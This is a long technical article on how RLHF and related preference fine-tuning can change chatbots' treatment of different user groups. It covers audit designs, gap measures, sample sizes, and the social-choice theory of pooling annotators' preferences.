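# Whose preferences RLHF encodes: evidence from unequal outcomes across user groups

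## How preference fine-tuning works and what unequal treatment of users means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and most leading chatbots since then have been trained with RLHF or a related method. The judgements come from particular people, usually paid contractors, or from another language model that stands in for them. The users are a much larger and more varied group, who write in different dialects and languages, have names that suggest a gender or an ethnicity, and disagree about politics and religion. Training on the judges' preferences could make a model serve some of these users worse than others. It could also make service more equal, if the judges mark down careless or prejudiced answers. RLHF is only one of several training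 steps that can change how a model treats people, so telling which effect it has had requires some knowledge of those steps.

### From base model to chatbot

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn a base model into an assistant.

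Post-training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers token by token, using the same objective as in pretraining. After SFT, the model answers a question like "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris".

Preference fine-tuning comes next and needs different data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the classic recipe, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators (the people who judge model answers) ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. SFT used about 13,000 prompts, and the comparisons used about 33,000. Unlike an example answer, a comparison also includes an answer to avoid.

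The comparisons train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. To get from pairs to numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r is the reward. If the rewards are equal, an annotator has a 50% chance of preferring answer 1. If answer 1's reward is one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The formula has no term for who the annotator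 is, so when two annotators disagree about a pair, their choices push the same reward difference in opposite directions.

In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

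where D is the set of prompts, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from, normally the SFT model. The second term is a penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, training tends to drift towards odd text that scores highly only because the reward model never met anything like it.

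For a given reward this objective has an exact solution, from which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start their own derivation:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the ideal result of RLHF is the SFT model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Differences between user groups that were already in the SFT model therefore carry over.

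Even when the reward is the same for both groups, the formula alone doesn't determine whether fine-tuning widens or narrows the gap between them. Suppose a question has one good and one poor answer, and the good one earns one more point of reward whoever asks. Users who write standard English start with a 50% chance of getting the good answer, and users who write in a dialect start with 20%. With β = 1, the chances become 73% and 40%, and the gap grows from 30 percentage points to 33. With β = 0.5, a weaker penalty, they become 88% and 65%, and the gap shrinks to 23.

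Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for r and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

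Training on this loss raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with the most weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF and uses the same kind of data, so it can also pass on a bias in the preference pairs to the model. An auditor has no separate reward model to examine and must work out the implicit reward from the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to answers. DPO also makes it easy to reuse a public set of comparisons, so one set of judgements can shape many models.

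AI feedback replaces the annotator with a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed a version of it at the AI company Anthropic to make a chatbot less harmful. They gave a model a prompt, two answers and a principle from a written list of about ten, the "constitution", and asked which answer fitted the principle better. The model's choices then served as the comparisons, and the rest of the process was the same as in RLHF. Human preferences still influenced the process. Human annotators judged helpfulness, human feedback had already shaped the initial assistant, and the researchers chose the principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way.

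AI judgements are appealing largely because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more and one AI judgement less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI judgements have low noise and high bias. The claim about human data is open to some doubt where user groups are concerned, because contractors from similar backgrounds can share a slant as easily as they can make random errors. His claim about AI judgements seems right, because a model that marks down a certain dialect will probably do so consistently, and more data will not average that out.

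Training pipelines in 2026 are more complicated than this. Lambert describes repeated rounds of training, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and, in some recipes, a final stage that merges several specialist models into one. Preference fine-tuning is still one part of these pipelines.

### Where somebody's preferences enter

Ouyang and colleagues devote a section of their paper to the question of whom they were aligning InstructGPT to. Their answer is a specific set of people, and they do not claim that these were the right ones. With AI feedback added, preferences can enter in at least five places:

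- The prompts decide which needs get any training at all. Most of InstructGPT's came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Over 96% of the data was in English.
- The example answers in SFT set a register and a manner, and the model copies both along with the content.
- The annotators choose between answers. InstructGPT had about forty, and for most comparisons a single person decided.
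- Written guidelines tell the annotators, or the judging model, what to prefer. OpenAI's researchers told annotators to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. Companies now publish longer documents of intended behaviour. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, list several of Anthropic's Claude models among the authors, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a comparable framework.
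- The judging model brings tendencies of its own, among them a liking for its own answers over those of other models, which Lambert counts among the known biases of such judges. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude itself produces rankings of possible responses, which can go into the training of later versions.

Some of these entry points affect more than one training stage. Example answers are used in SFT, prompts matter in both SFT and the preference stage, and a constitution can be used in either. Bai and colleagues, for example, also had their model criticise and rewrite its own answers, then used the rewritten ones for supervised training. Finding that a finished chatbot reflects one group's preferences therefore does not by itself show that preference fine-tuning was the cause.

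Pretraining may also contribute to unequal treatment. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3, its base model. People disagree about how much such a small stage can change. The 2023 paper *LIMA* argues that knowledge and ability come almost entirely from pretraining, and that post-training mostly selects a format and a style. Lambert accepts that the base model sets most of a chatbot's potential but disagrees that post-training mostly affects format and style, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores on a range of reasoning tests. The dispute matters less for user groups than it might seem, because even if post-training changed only style, a model could stop following a dialect or start to assume its reader is American while its factual knowledge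 stayed the same.

### What counts as unequal treatment

Most older research on fairness in machine learning concerns people whom a system ranks or describes, such as applicants for a loan or a job. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call this third-person fairness and distinguish it from first-person fairness, which is fairness to the user. They point out that people use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. Askell and colleagues similarly distinguish users, on whose behalf Claude should act, from third parties, whose interests it should only take into account. One chat can involve both kinds of fairness, as when a woman asks for help with a reference letter for another woman. A model can also do well on one kind and badly on the other. For example, it might never insult Nigerians but still misunderstand Nigerian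 users.

Two terms from American discrimination law help to sort the causes of unequal outcomes. Disparate treatment means that the model answers the same request differently because of a cue to the user's group. The cue is explicit if the user states their group and implicit if a name, dialect or style reveals it. The standard test is a matched pair of prompts that differ only in that cue. Disparate impact means that outcomes differ between groups, whatever the cause. For example, a model trained on very little Bengali will serve Bengali speakers worse even if no cue to their identity affects its answers.

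Eloundou and colleagues tested for disparate treatment by replaying the first message of real ChatGPT conversations under different user names. Replies vary from run to run, so the test has to compare many replies rather than a single pair. In one case, a user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", and ChatGPT sometimes proposed educational projects and sometimes engineering ones, with the proportions depending on the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference between the names vanished. The researchers acknowledge that name swaps miss the effects of differences in what real groups ask and how they write, because the message is held fixed.

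Dialect makes the two terms hard to separate. When someone writes in African American Language (AAL, which many papers call AAVE or AAE), the dialect is both a cue to the user's group and part of the text the model has to interpret. A worse answer may come from an association with the group or from misreading the text, and a matched pair alone is not enough to distinguish these causes. A difference in answers is also not always a fault. Eloundou and colleagues note that names are an unreliable guide to anyone's group, which is a reason to ignore them, but that some users may be better off with answers adapted to them.

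Researchers also use the word "bias" for different outcomes. One is worse service, which means a less accurate, less clear or less useful answer to the same request. Another is stereotyping. If Mary and John describe the same interests and the chatbot suggests nursing to her and medicine to him, both answers may be accurate and well written, so a quality score would not reveal the stereotyping.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines to answer. If it is higher for one group on identical harmless requests, that group gets worse service. But on some tests, declining is correct. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses a set of questions in which, for instance, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the model must pick who planted the bomb. The correct answer is "unknown" unless the text says who did it. A model that became more cautious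 on all requests could do better on a test like this while becoming less useful.

Disagreement with a group's opinions is a separate issue because opinion questions have no correct answer. Elle compares the answers that a reward model favours on survey questions with the answers that members of a group actually gave, and tests for stereotypes separately. A large difference between the two sets of answers means that the reward model represents the group's views poorly, but not necessarily that members of the group get worse help with a tax form. A model that matched their opinions exactly might still misread their dialect.

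The gap between two groups of users is the difference in their results on one outcome, such as accuracy or refusal rate. The change in the gap from a training stage is the gap after that stage minus the gap before it. For preference fine-tuning, the comparison must be with the SFT model, because a comparison with the base model would also include the effects of SFT. Preference fine-tuning may shrink the gap or widen it, possibly widening it even while both groups get better answers. It may also change the kind of gap, for example if stereotyped replies become rare and refusals to one group become common.

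Few studies have the models needed for this comparison. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, examined four openly available chat models and looked for the SFT version of each. SFT versions were available for the three models that had learned from GPT-4's judgements, but Meta had not released one for Llama 2 Chat, the only model of the four trained on human preferences.

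## Measuring whether fine-tuning changed a gap

To find out whether preference fine-tuning changed how a model serves two groups, researchers need comparable requests from both groups and a fair way to score the answers. They can then give the model the same requests before and after fine-tuning. Most methods for building the requests come from audits of finished chatbots, where there was no earlier version to compare with.

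### How audits vary the user

Swapping names, as Eloundou and colleagues did, changes the least. In 2024 ChatGPT had a name available in about 15% of chats, so the test resembles real use. Ratings of harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as high when the name came from the chatbot's memory of earlier chats as when it came from a profile the user had filled in.

A biography is a much stronger signal. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes an audit in which Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short biographies before multiple-choice questions. They varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin, but kept the questions the same. The questions had known answers, so accuracy was easy to score. However, few real users describe their schooling before asking a science question.

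Translating a request into a dialect is meant to preserve its meaning, but it can easily introduce differences other than dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) show this in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. They examined pairs of tweets from earlier research, in which crowdworkers had translated AAL into standard American English. The workers were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, but they often removed swearing too, against instructions. In more than 10% of pairs, the AAL tweet contained more swear words than its translation, so a model that responds badly to swearing could seem to respond badly to the dialect.

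Harvey and colleagues recommend collecting requests from native speakers. Where that is too expensive, they suggest Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard English into dialect using linguists' descriptions. They advise against using a language model for this because it tends to exaggerate dialect features. Haq and Saldías avoided part of the problem by putting only the task's instruction into dialect. But their AAL condition depends on one sentence, which begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and a different sentence might have changed the result.

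To compare languages, researchers usually translate the same questions into each one. A lower score in Bengali might come from a shortage of Bengali training text, a clumsy translation or a question that assumes American knowledge. These causes are hard to separate in a single audit. Bad translations distort a comparison of scores before and after fine-tuning less, because they lower the score at both stages.

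Only comparing real users' conversations captures the differences in topic and style that name swaps miss, but this comparison holds almost nothing fixed. Researchers can compromise by putting a real person's earlier conversation before a fixed question. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, consider this the most realistic cue, because a chatbot has the earlier conversation from the user's second message onward.

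### Why explicit and implicit cues can disagree

An auditor who uses one demographic cue hopes another would have led to the same conclusion. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. They chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender. They attached a first name, a real person's earlier conversation or an explicit label such as "User is a Black male" to each question, or translated the question into AAL. They ran 14.8 million prompts in total on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

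In eight of the nine combinations of three kinds of advice and three models, at least two cues gave racial differences in opposite directions, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight. An auditor using a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority is not necessarily correct. Dialect disagreed with it most often, which could mean dialect picks up something real that the other cues miss.

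The cues differ in how clearly they signal a group. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the prompt. Llama and GPT-5.2 identified Black users more than 99% of the time when given an explicit label. The rate was 4.7% to 35.6% with names, 14.5% for Llama and 9.7% for GPT-5.2 with AAL, and below 2% with earlier conversations. An audit that finds no difference between names may therefore have used names that the model did not connect with any group.

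Cues to a user's identity also change the prompt in other ways. Dialect alters its grammar and vocabulary, and an earlier conversation adds a topic and a lot of text. OLMo 2 never predicted from AAL that a user was Black, yet its answers differed more between AAL and standard English than the other two models' answers did. So a model can answer dialect speakers differently without measurably inferring who they are.

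Weeber and colleagues ran a similar comparison with six cues, seven models and about 10.5 million responses. Average responses correlated strongly across cues, but the choice of cue still changed which groups appeared to differ, and explicit cues produced larger differences. This result sounds milder than that of Tonneau and colleagues, but the two are compatible. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, the shifts caused by a given cue were nearly the same for Black and White users (a correlation of about 0.98), while the shifts caused by different cues were much less alike within the same group (about 0.66). Because the effect of group is small, a modest effect of cue can reverse it.

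This matters for preference fine-tuning because annotators and guideline writers can spot an explicit label more easily than a dialect feature, so training could remove a model's reaction to the label but not to the dialect. Haq and Saldías suspect something similar after finding that one model refused more often when users said they were Black but rarely when users wrote in AAL. But they tested only finished models, so they cannot show that training produced the pattern.

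The form of the question can matter as much as the cue. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models about groups one at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?") and side by side (Mary or James?). On three of five gender tests, models showed little preference when asked about one group at a time and clearer preferences when they had to choose. This difference between the formats disappeared when the text contained enough information to settle the answer. A chatbot answers one user at a time, so the separate questions are closer to ordinary use, and the forced choice is better treated as a stress test. A before-and-after study can use either format, as long as it uses the same one at every stage.

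### The gap and the change in the gap

In symbols, with $a_{A,s}$ and $a_{B,s}$ as the accuracies for groups A and B after training stage $s$, the gap and the change in the gap are

$$G_s = a_{A,s} - a_{B,s}, \qquad \Delta G = G_{\text{after}} - G_{\text{before}}.$$

An invented example shows why the stage matters:

| Stage | Group A correct | Group B correct | Gap | Ratio of accuracies (B/A) | Ratio of error rates (B/A) |
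|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% | 8% | 0 points | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After SFT | 44% | 31% | 13 points | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| After preference stage | 45% | 30% | 15 points | 0.67 | 1.27 |

Both groups are far better off with the finished model than with the base model, but the gap between them grew from 0 to 15 points, and 13 of those points came from SFT. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows might attribute all 15 to RLHF, and would miss that group B lost a point in the preference stage while group A gained one.

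In the same data, group B gets a correct answer two-thirds as often as group A after the preference stage, and a wrong one 1.27 times as often. The difference and both ratios show a widening gap here, but they can disagree. Suppose a further round of training raises accuracy to 90% for group A and 80% for group B. The difference falls to 10 points and the ratio of accuracies rises to 0.89, which both suggest a narrower gap, but the ratio of error rates rises to 2.0, so group B now gets wrong answers twice as often as group A. That ratio may matter most for medical advice, where errors cause the harm. It is safest to report each group's score at each stage, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a chatbot that never responds has no name bias, and reporting scores also helps readers spot this trivial kind of equality.

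Stereotyping needs a different calculation because the answers can't be compared on accuracy. Suppose a chatbot suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In a random pair of replies, one to a woman and one to a man, there is a 25% chance that the woman gets teaching and the man gets engineering, which looks like a stereotype. There is also a 25% chance of the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first, which correctly gives zero here because the name has no effect.

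For preference data, equal scores can be the wrong goal. Two people may want different answers, so a reward model that gave both the same rewards would misrepresent at least one of them. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, argue for accuracy parity instead: preferences may differ between people, but a model should predict everyone's preferences about equally well. If $E_u$ is the model's error rate on the choices of person $u$, their simplest measure is the largest difference between any two people,

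$$G_{\max} = \max_{u,u'}\,(E_u - E_{u'}).$$

They also apply measures of income inequality to the errors. The Gini coefficient averages the differences between all pairs of people and divides by twice the mean error. The Kuznets ratio compares the people with the highest errors to those with the lowest, and the Atkinson index has a setting for how much weight one end of the distribution gets. Because it divides by the mean, the Gini coefficient, like the ratio of error rates, can rise when everyone's error falls by the same amount. For two people with errors of 20% and 30%, it is 0.10. If both errors fall by 15 points, to 5% and 15%, it rises to 0.25.

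Accuracy parity suits reward models better than requiring equal rewards, but it has weaknesses. A person who chooses inconsistently will be hard to predict however fair the model is. A model could also reach parity by predicting everyone's choices badly, which is why Gowaikar and colleagues also report the average error. And a chatbot trained with a reward model that predicts two groups equally well may still serve one of them worse. The more immediate obstacle is that calculating these measures requires knowing who made each choice, and several well-known preference datasets, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, do not identify annotators. Gowaikar and colleagues had to use ratings of generated images, Montreal street scenes and jokes.

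### Separating the weights from the prompt

The zero gap in the first row of the example may be misleading, because base models often fail to answer in a form that a test can score. If a share $u$ of answers is usable and a share $c$ of those is correct, measured accuracy is $u \times c$. For example, a base model might get 44% right for group A and 31% for group B if all its answers were usable. If only a fifth are usable, it scores 8.8% and 6.2%, and the 13-point gap shrinks to 2.6 points. SFT then teaches the model to answer in the right form, so a gap that already existed after pretraining appears to be new.

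*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tried to compare step-by-step reasoning in the base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. A clean comparison was impossible because only the tuned version reliably produced the numbered steps that the test needed. One remedy is to give the base model a few worked examples and let it continue the pattern. Another is to use a test made up of unfinished sentences, which both versions can complete, as in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). Either way, researchers should report the share of usable answers for each group and stage.

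A second problem is that the prompt format usually changes along with the weights. Chatbots are trained to use a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, but base models haven't learned to use it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), prompts in chat format made a small Qwen3 base model produce gibberish. If researchers test the base model with plain text and the tuned model with its template, they can't tell whether the new weights or the template changed the gap.

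Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, separated the two with three conditions:

1. the base model with a plain completion prompt
2. the tuned model with the same completion prompt
3. the tuned model with its chat template

The difference between conditions 1 and 2 comes from the weights, and the difference between 2 and 3 from the format. The completion prompt looked like a page from a survey database, with two finished records on neutral topics, one of them commuting, and a third for the model to complete. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave usable answers at least 99.9% of the time both before and after tuning, so the floor on usable answers was not a problem.

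Rennard and Xypolopoulos studied how well models imitate survey respondents. When a prompt combined two characteristics, such as Black and Republican, the model's predictions mostly reflected one of them. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, race was the dominant characteristic 10.8 percentage points less often than in the real survey answers. Tuning the weights changed that shortfall by 0.6 points, and the chat template changed it by 0.0. The shortfall for religion was 5.3 points, and it too barely moved. Both shortfalls therefore existed before any post-training, but it is less certain whether post-training altered them. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of tuning on race runs from −3.5 to +4.7 points, so the data are compatible with tuning having removed a third of the race shortfall.

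The completion prompt, in turn, may put the tuned model at a disadvantage. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) retested 21 tuned models with each model's own chat template because of this concern. Rennard and Xypolopoulos's third condition serves the same purpose. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) adds the missing fourth combination, the base model with the chat template, but this is informative only if the base model can handle that format.

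Three conditions still cannot isolate the preference stage. Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge that their tuned models had been through both SFT and preference optimisation. Adding the SFT version would fix this. It would also remove most of the format problem from the comparison that matters here, because the versions before and after the preference stage can normally use the same template. Eloundou and colleagues had such pairs at OpenAI, but they note that other measures taken after SFT may explain part of the difference.

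### Scoring the answers

Many audits use a language model to judge open-ended answers, and that model may itself be biased. When Eloundou and colleagues told GPT-4o which group received each reply, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the groups. They had more success when they hid the groups and asked whether either way of matching the replies to the groups would be stereotypical, and if so, which. They also showed GPT-4o each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first reply.

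The judge's ratings correlated with those of human raters at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.67 for Black and White users, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White users. A change in the gender gap on this measure is therefore much easier to trust than a change in the Hispanic-White gap. Judges from other model families did not agree substantially better with human raters overall.

When the same judge scores both stages, its bias cancels out only if the bias lowers one group's scores by the same amount each time. Suppose a judge marks down replies written in AAL, and preference fine-tuning makes the model stop replying in AAL. Scores on replies to AAL speakers would rise even if those speakers found the new replies no more useful. Having human raters from each group score a sample of replies from each stage would reveal this.

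Haq and Saldías avoided judges of this kind and searched for refusals with a list of phrases, but they still had to decide what counted as a refusal. Of 1,743 replies that failed to do the task, only 38 were outright refusals. Most of the others were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Users who said they were White got the most outright refusals (15), and users who said they were Black got the most evasions (630). Either group can therefore appear the worst served, depending on how refusal is defined.

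### How many prompts an audit needs

Small gaps require many prompts. To detect a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it if it exists) at the 5% significance level, the approximate number per group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

For refusal rates of 7% and 10%, the required sample is 7.85 × (0.0651 + 0.09) / 0.0009, or about 1,350 independent prompts per group. Detecting the 13-point gap after SFT in the invented example takes only about 210 per group. If unusable answers shrink that gap to 2.6 points, detecting it takes about 1,600.

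A change in the gap is harder to detect than the gap itself, because four scores contribute random error instead of two. In the example, the preference stage widened the gap by 2 points. Detecting this change would take about 18,000 prompts per group at each stage if every measurement used new prompts. Using the same prompts before and after the preference stage greatly reduces the number needed, because only prompts whose outcome changes add noise. If the stage changes the outcome on 10% of each group's prompts, about 3,900 prompts per group are enough.

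These calculations assume independent answers, but answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so repeating a prompt adds less information than writing a new one. With $m$ answers per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $N$ answers are worth about $N/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 1,800. The huge totals in some audits are therefore worth fewer independent answers than they suggest. Weeber and colleagues' 10.5 million responses, for example, came from 1,666 questions. Rennard and Xypolopoulos collected 21 million simulated answer distributions but took the more cautious approach of calculating their main confidence intervals by resampling the 15 rounds of the survey.

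Testing many groups and tasks produces false positives. Eloundou and colleagues sorted prompts into 66 tasks. If a model treated two groups identically, 66 independent tests at the 5% level would produce about three significant differences on average, and the chance of at least one would be 97%. The Bonferroni correction, which they used when searching for differences in style, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With this correction for 66 tests, the refusal comparison above would need about 3,050 prompts per group instead of 1,350. In very large samples, even differences that few users would notice can be significant. With up to 100,000 prompts, Eloundou and colleagues found that differences of less than one percentage point could be significant.

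## What theory predicts when one reward serves several groups

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, even when groups of annotators want different answers. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out that score and how much it favours one group.

### Pooling two groups' judgements

Suppose annotators repeatedly compare the same two answers to one prompt. Group A supplies 80% of the judgements and picks answer 1 70% of the time. Group B supplies the other 20% and picks answer 1 only 10% of the time. The data carry no group labels, so the reward model learns from the pooled rate:

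$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

Let d be the reward of answer 1 minus the reward of answer 2. Training minimises the average loss

$$L(d) = -0.58 \log \sigma(d) - 0.42 \log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − 0.58, so the minimum is where σ(d) = 0.58, which gives

$$d = \ln\frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 0.32.$$

This number describes neither group. Group A's judgements alone would give a difference of 0.85, and group B's alone would give −2.20.

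In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the odds of answer 1 after training are its starting odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where β is the penalty weight. The table below assumes a starting model that gives each answer half the time. "Agreement" is the chance that a judgement from the group would favour the answer the model gives.

| Model | Gives answer 1 | Agreement, group A | Agreement, group B | Gap |
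|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the preference stage | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 points |
| After, with β = 1 | 58% | 53.2% | 43.6% | 9.6 points |
| After, with β = 0.1 | 96% | 68.5% | 13.1% | 55.4 points |

The last two rows have the same judgements and reward and differ only in the strength of optimisation. Stronger optimisation makes the gap almost six times as large. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that optimisation can turn errors that look minor in the reward into large ones in the trained model.

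Answer 1 wins because it has a majority of all the judgements, which the larger group's favourite won't always have. If group A picked it only 55% of the time, the pooled rate would be 46% and answer 2 would win, although group B supplies only a fifth of the data. A small group with firm preferences can outvote a large group with weak ones. Each group's influence also depends on its share of judgements rather than users, so group B could make up half of a chatbot's users and still have a fifth of the influence. With AI feedback, one model may supply every judgement. If its judgements matched group A's, the pooled rate would be 70%, and with β = 0.1 the trained model would give answer 1 more than 99.9% of the time.

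### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ask whether a trained model gives answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. They assume that the reward model represents those preferences perfectly and that training reaches the exact optimum, so any mismatch must come from the objective. They conclude that the proportions match in general only if β = 1 and the starting model gives every answer equal probability, which no real language model does.

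They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's answer practically disappears. A small β can cause it, as in the last row of the table. With no penalty, even a 51–49 split makes the model always give the more popular answer. A lopsided starting model can also cause collapse. If the SFT model never gives an answer, no finite reward will make the trained model give it. Even if answer 1 starts at 1%, the pooled reward from the example would raise it to only about 20% with β = 0.1.

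In experiments with Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies and found that the starting model usually rated one reply far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Two properties of text probabilities weaken this as evidence of lost opinions. A text's probability is a product over its tokens and tends to fall quickly with length, which the researchers suggest as a cause of the gap. A model can also express one opinion in thousands of wordings, so a large difference in probability between two texts need not mean a large difference between two views. The researchers add that β may have a fairly minor effect in practice, because real reward models are imperfect and β can help correct the scale of their scores.

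It is also unclear whether a model should give answers in proportion to how many annotators prefer them. If 58% of annotators recognise the correct answer to a factual question, a model that gives it 96% of the time is better than one that gives it 58% of the time. When groups really want different things, matching proportions gives every user the same random mix of answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes two equally common types of user, each of whom values only one of two answers. Every fixed mixture of the answers provides half of the possible benefit on average, whereas a model given each user's type could provide all of it.

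### Hidden context and the Borda count

The arithmetic is more complicated with more than two answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse how a reward is learned from judgements that depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator applied.

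Their main theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers, and a reward that can take any value for each answer. Under these assumptions, the learned reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating another answer. As in the two-answer example, this happens because each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one at the minimum of the loss, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate.

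The Borda count matches majority rule when there are two answers but can differ from it when there are three, as an example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three people rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats red by three votes to two, but red wins seven comparisons in total, against six for blue and two for green. The highest reward therefore goes to red, a compromise that nobody ranks last, even though three of the five people rank blue first.

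So pooling does not always sacrifice a minority. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those that divide people, though critics object that this rewards blandness. The protection is fragile. The result depends on which answers the annotators happen to see, and blue would win if green were left out of the comparison. Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the rule to one that counts majority contests won, and blue wins under that rule too. Annotators could also change the result by lying. If blue's three supporters pretended to like red least, blue would win with six points, against five for green and four for red.

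The Borda count also takes little account of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and would slightly prefer other content, while the rest need the grants to afford college. Showing the information has the higher average benefit, but it loses four comparisons out of five. If the model mentioned the grants half the time before training, training on this reward would reduce that to 20% of the time with β = 1, and to about once in a million replies with β = 0.1.

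Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking agrees with average benefit when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because people differ much more about the grant information than about the alternative. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from anonymous comparisons of this kind. They do not consider underweighting strong preferences purely a fault, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

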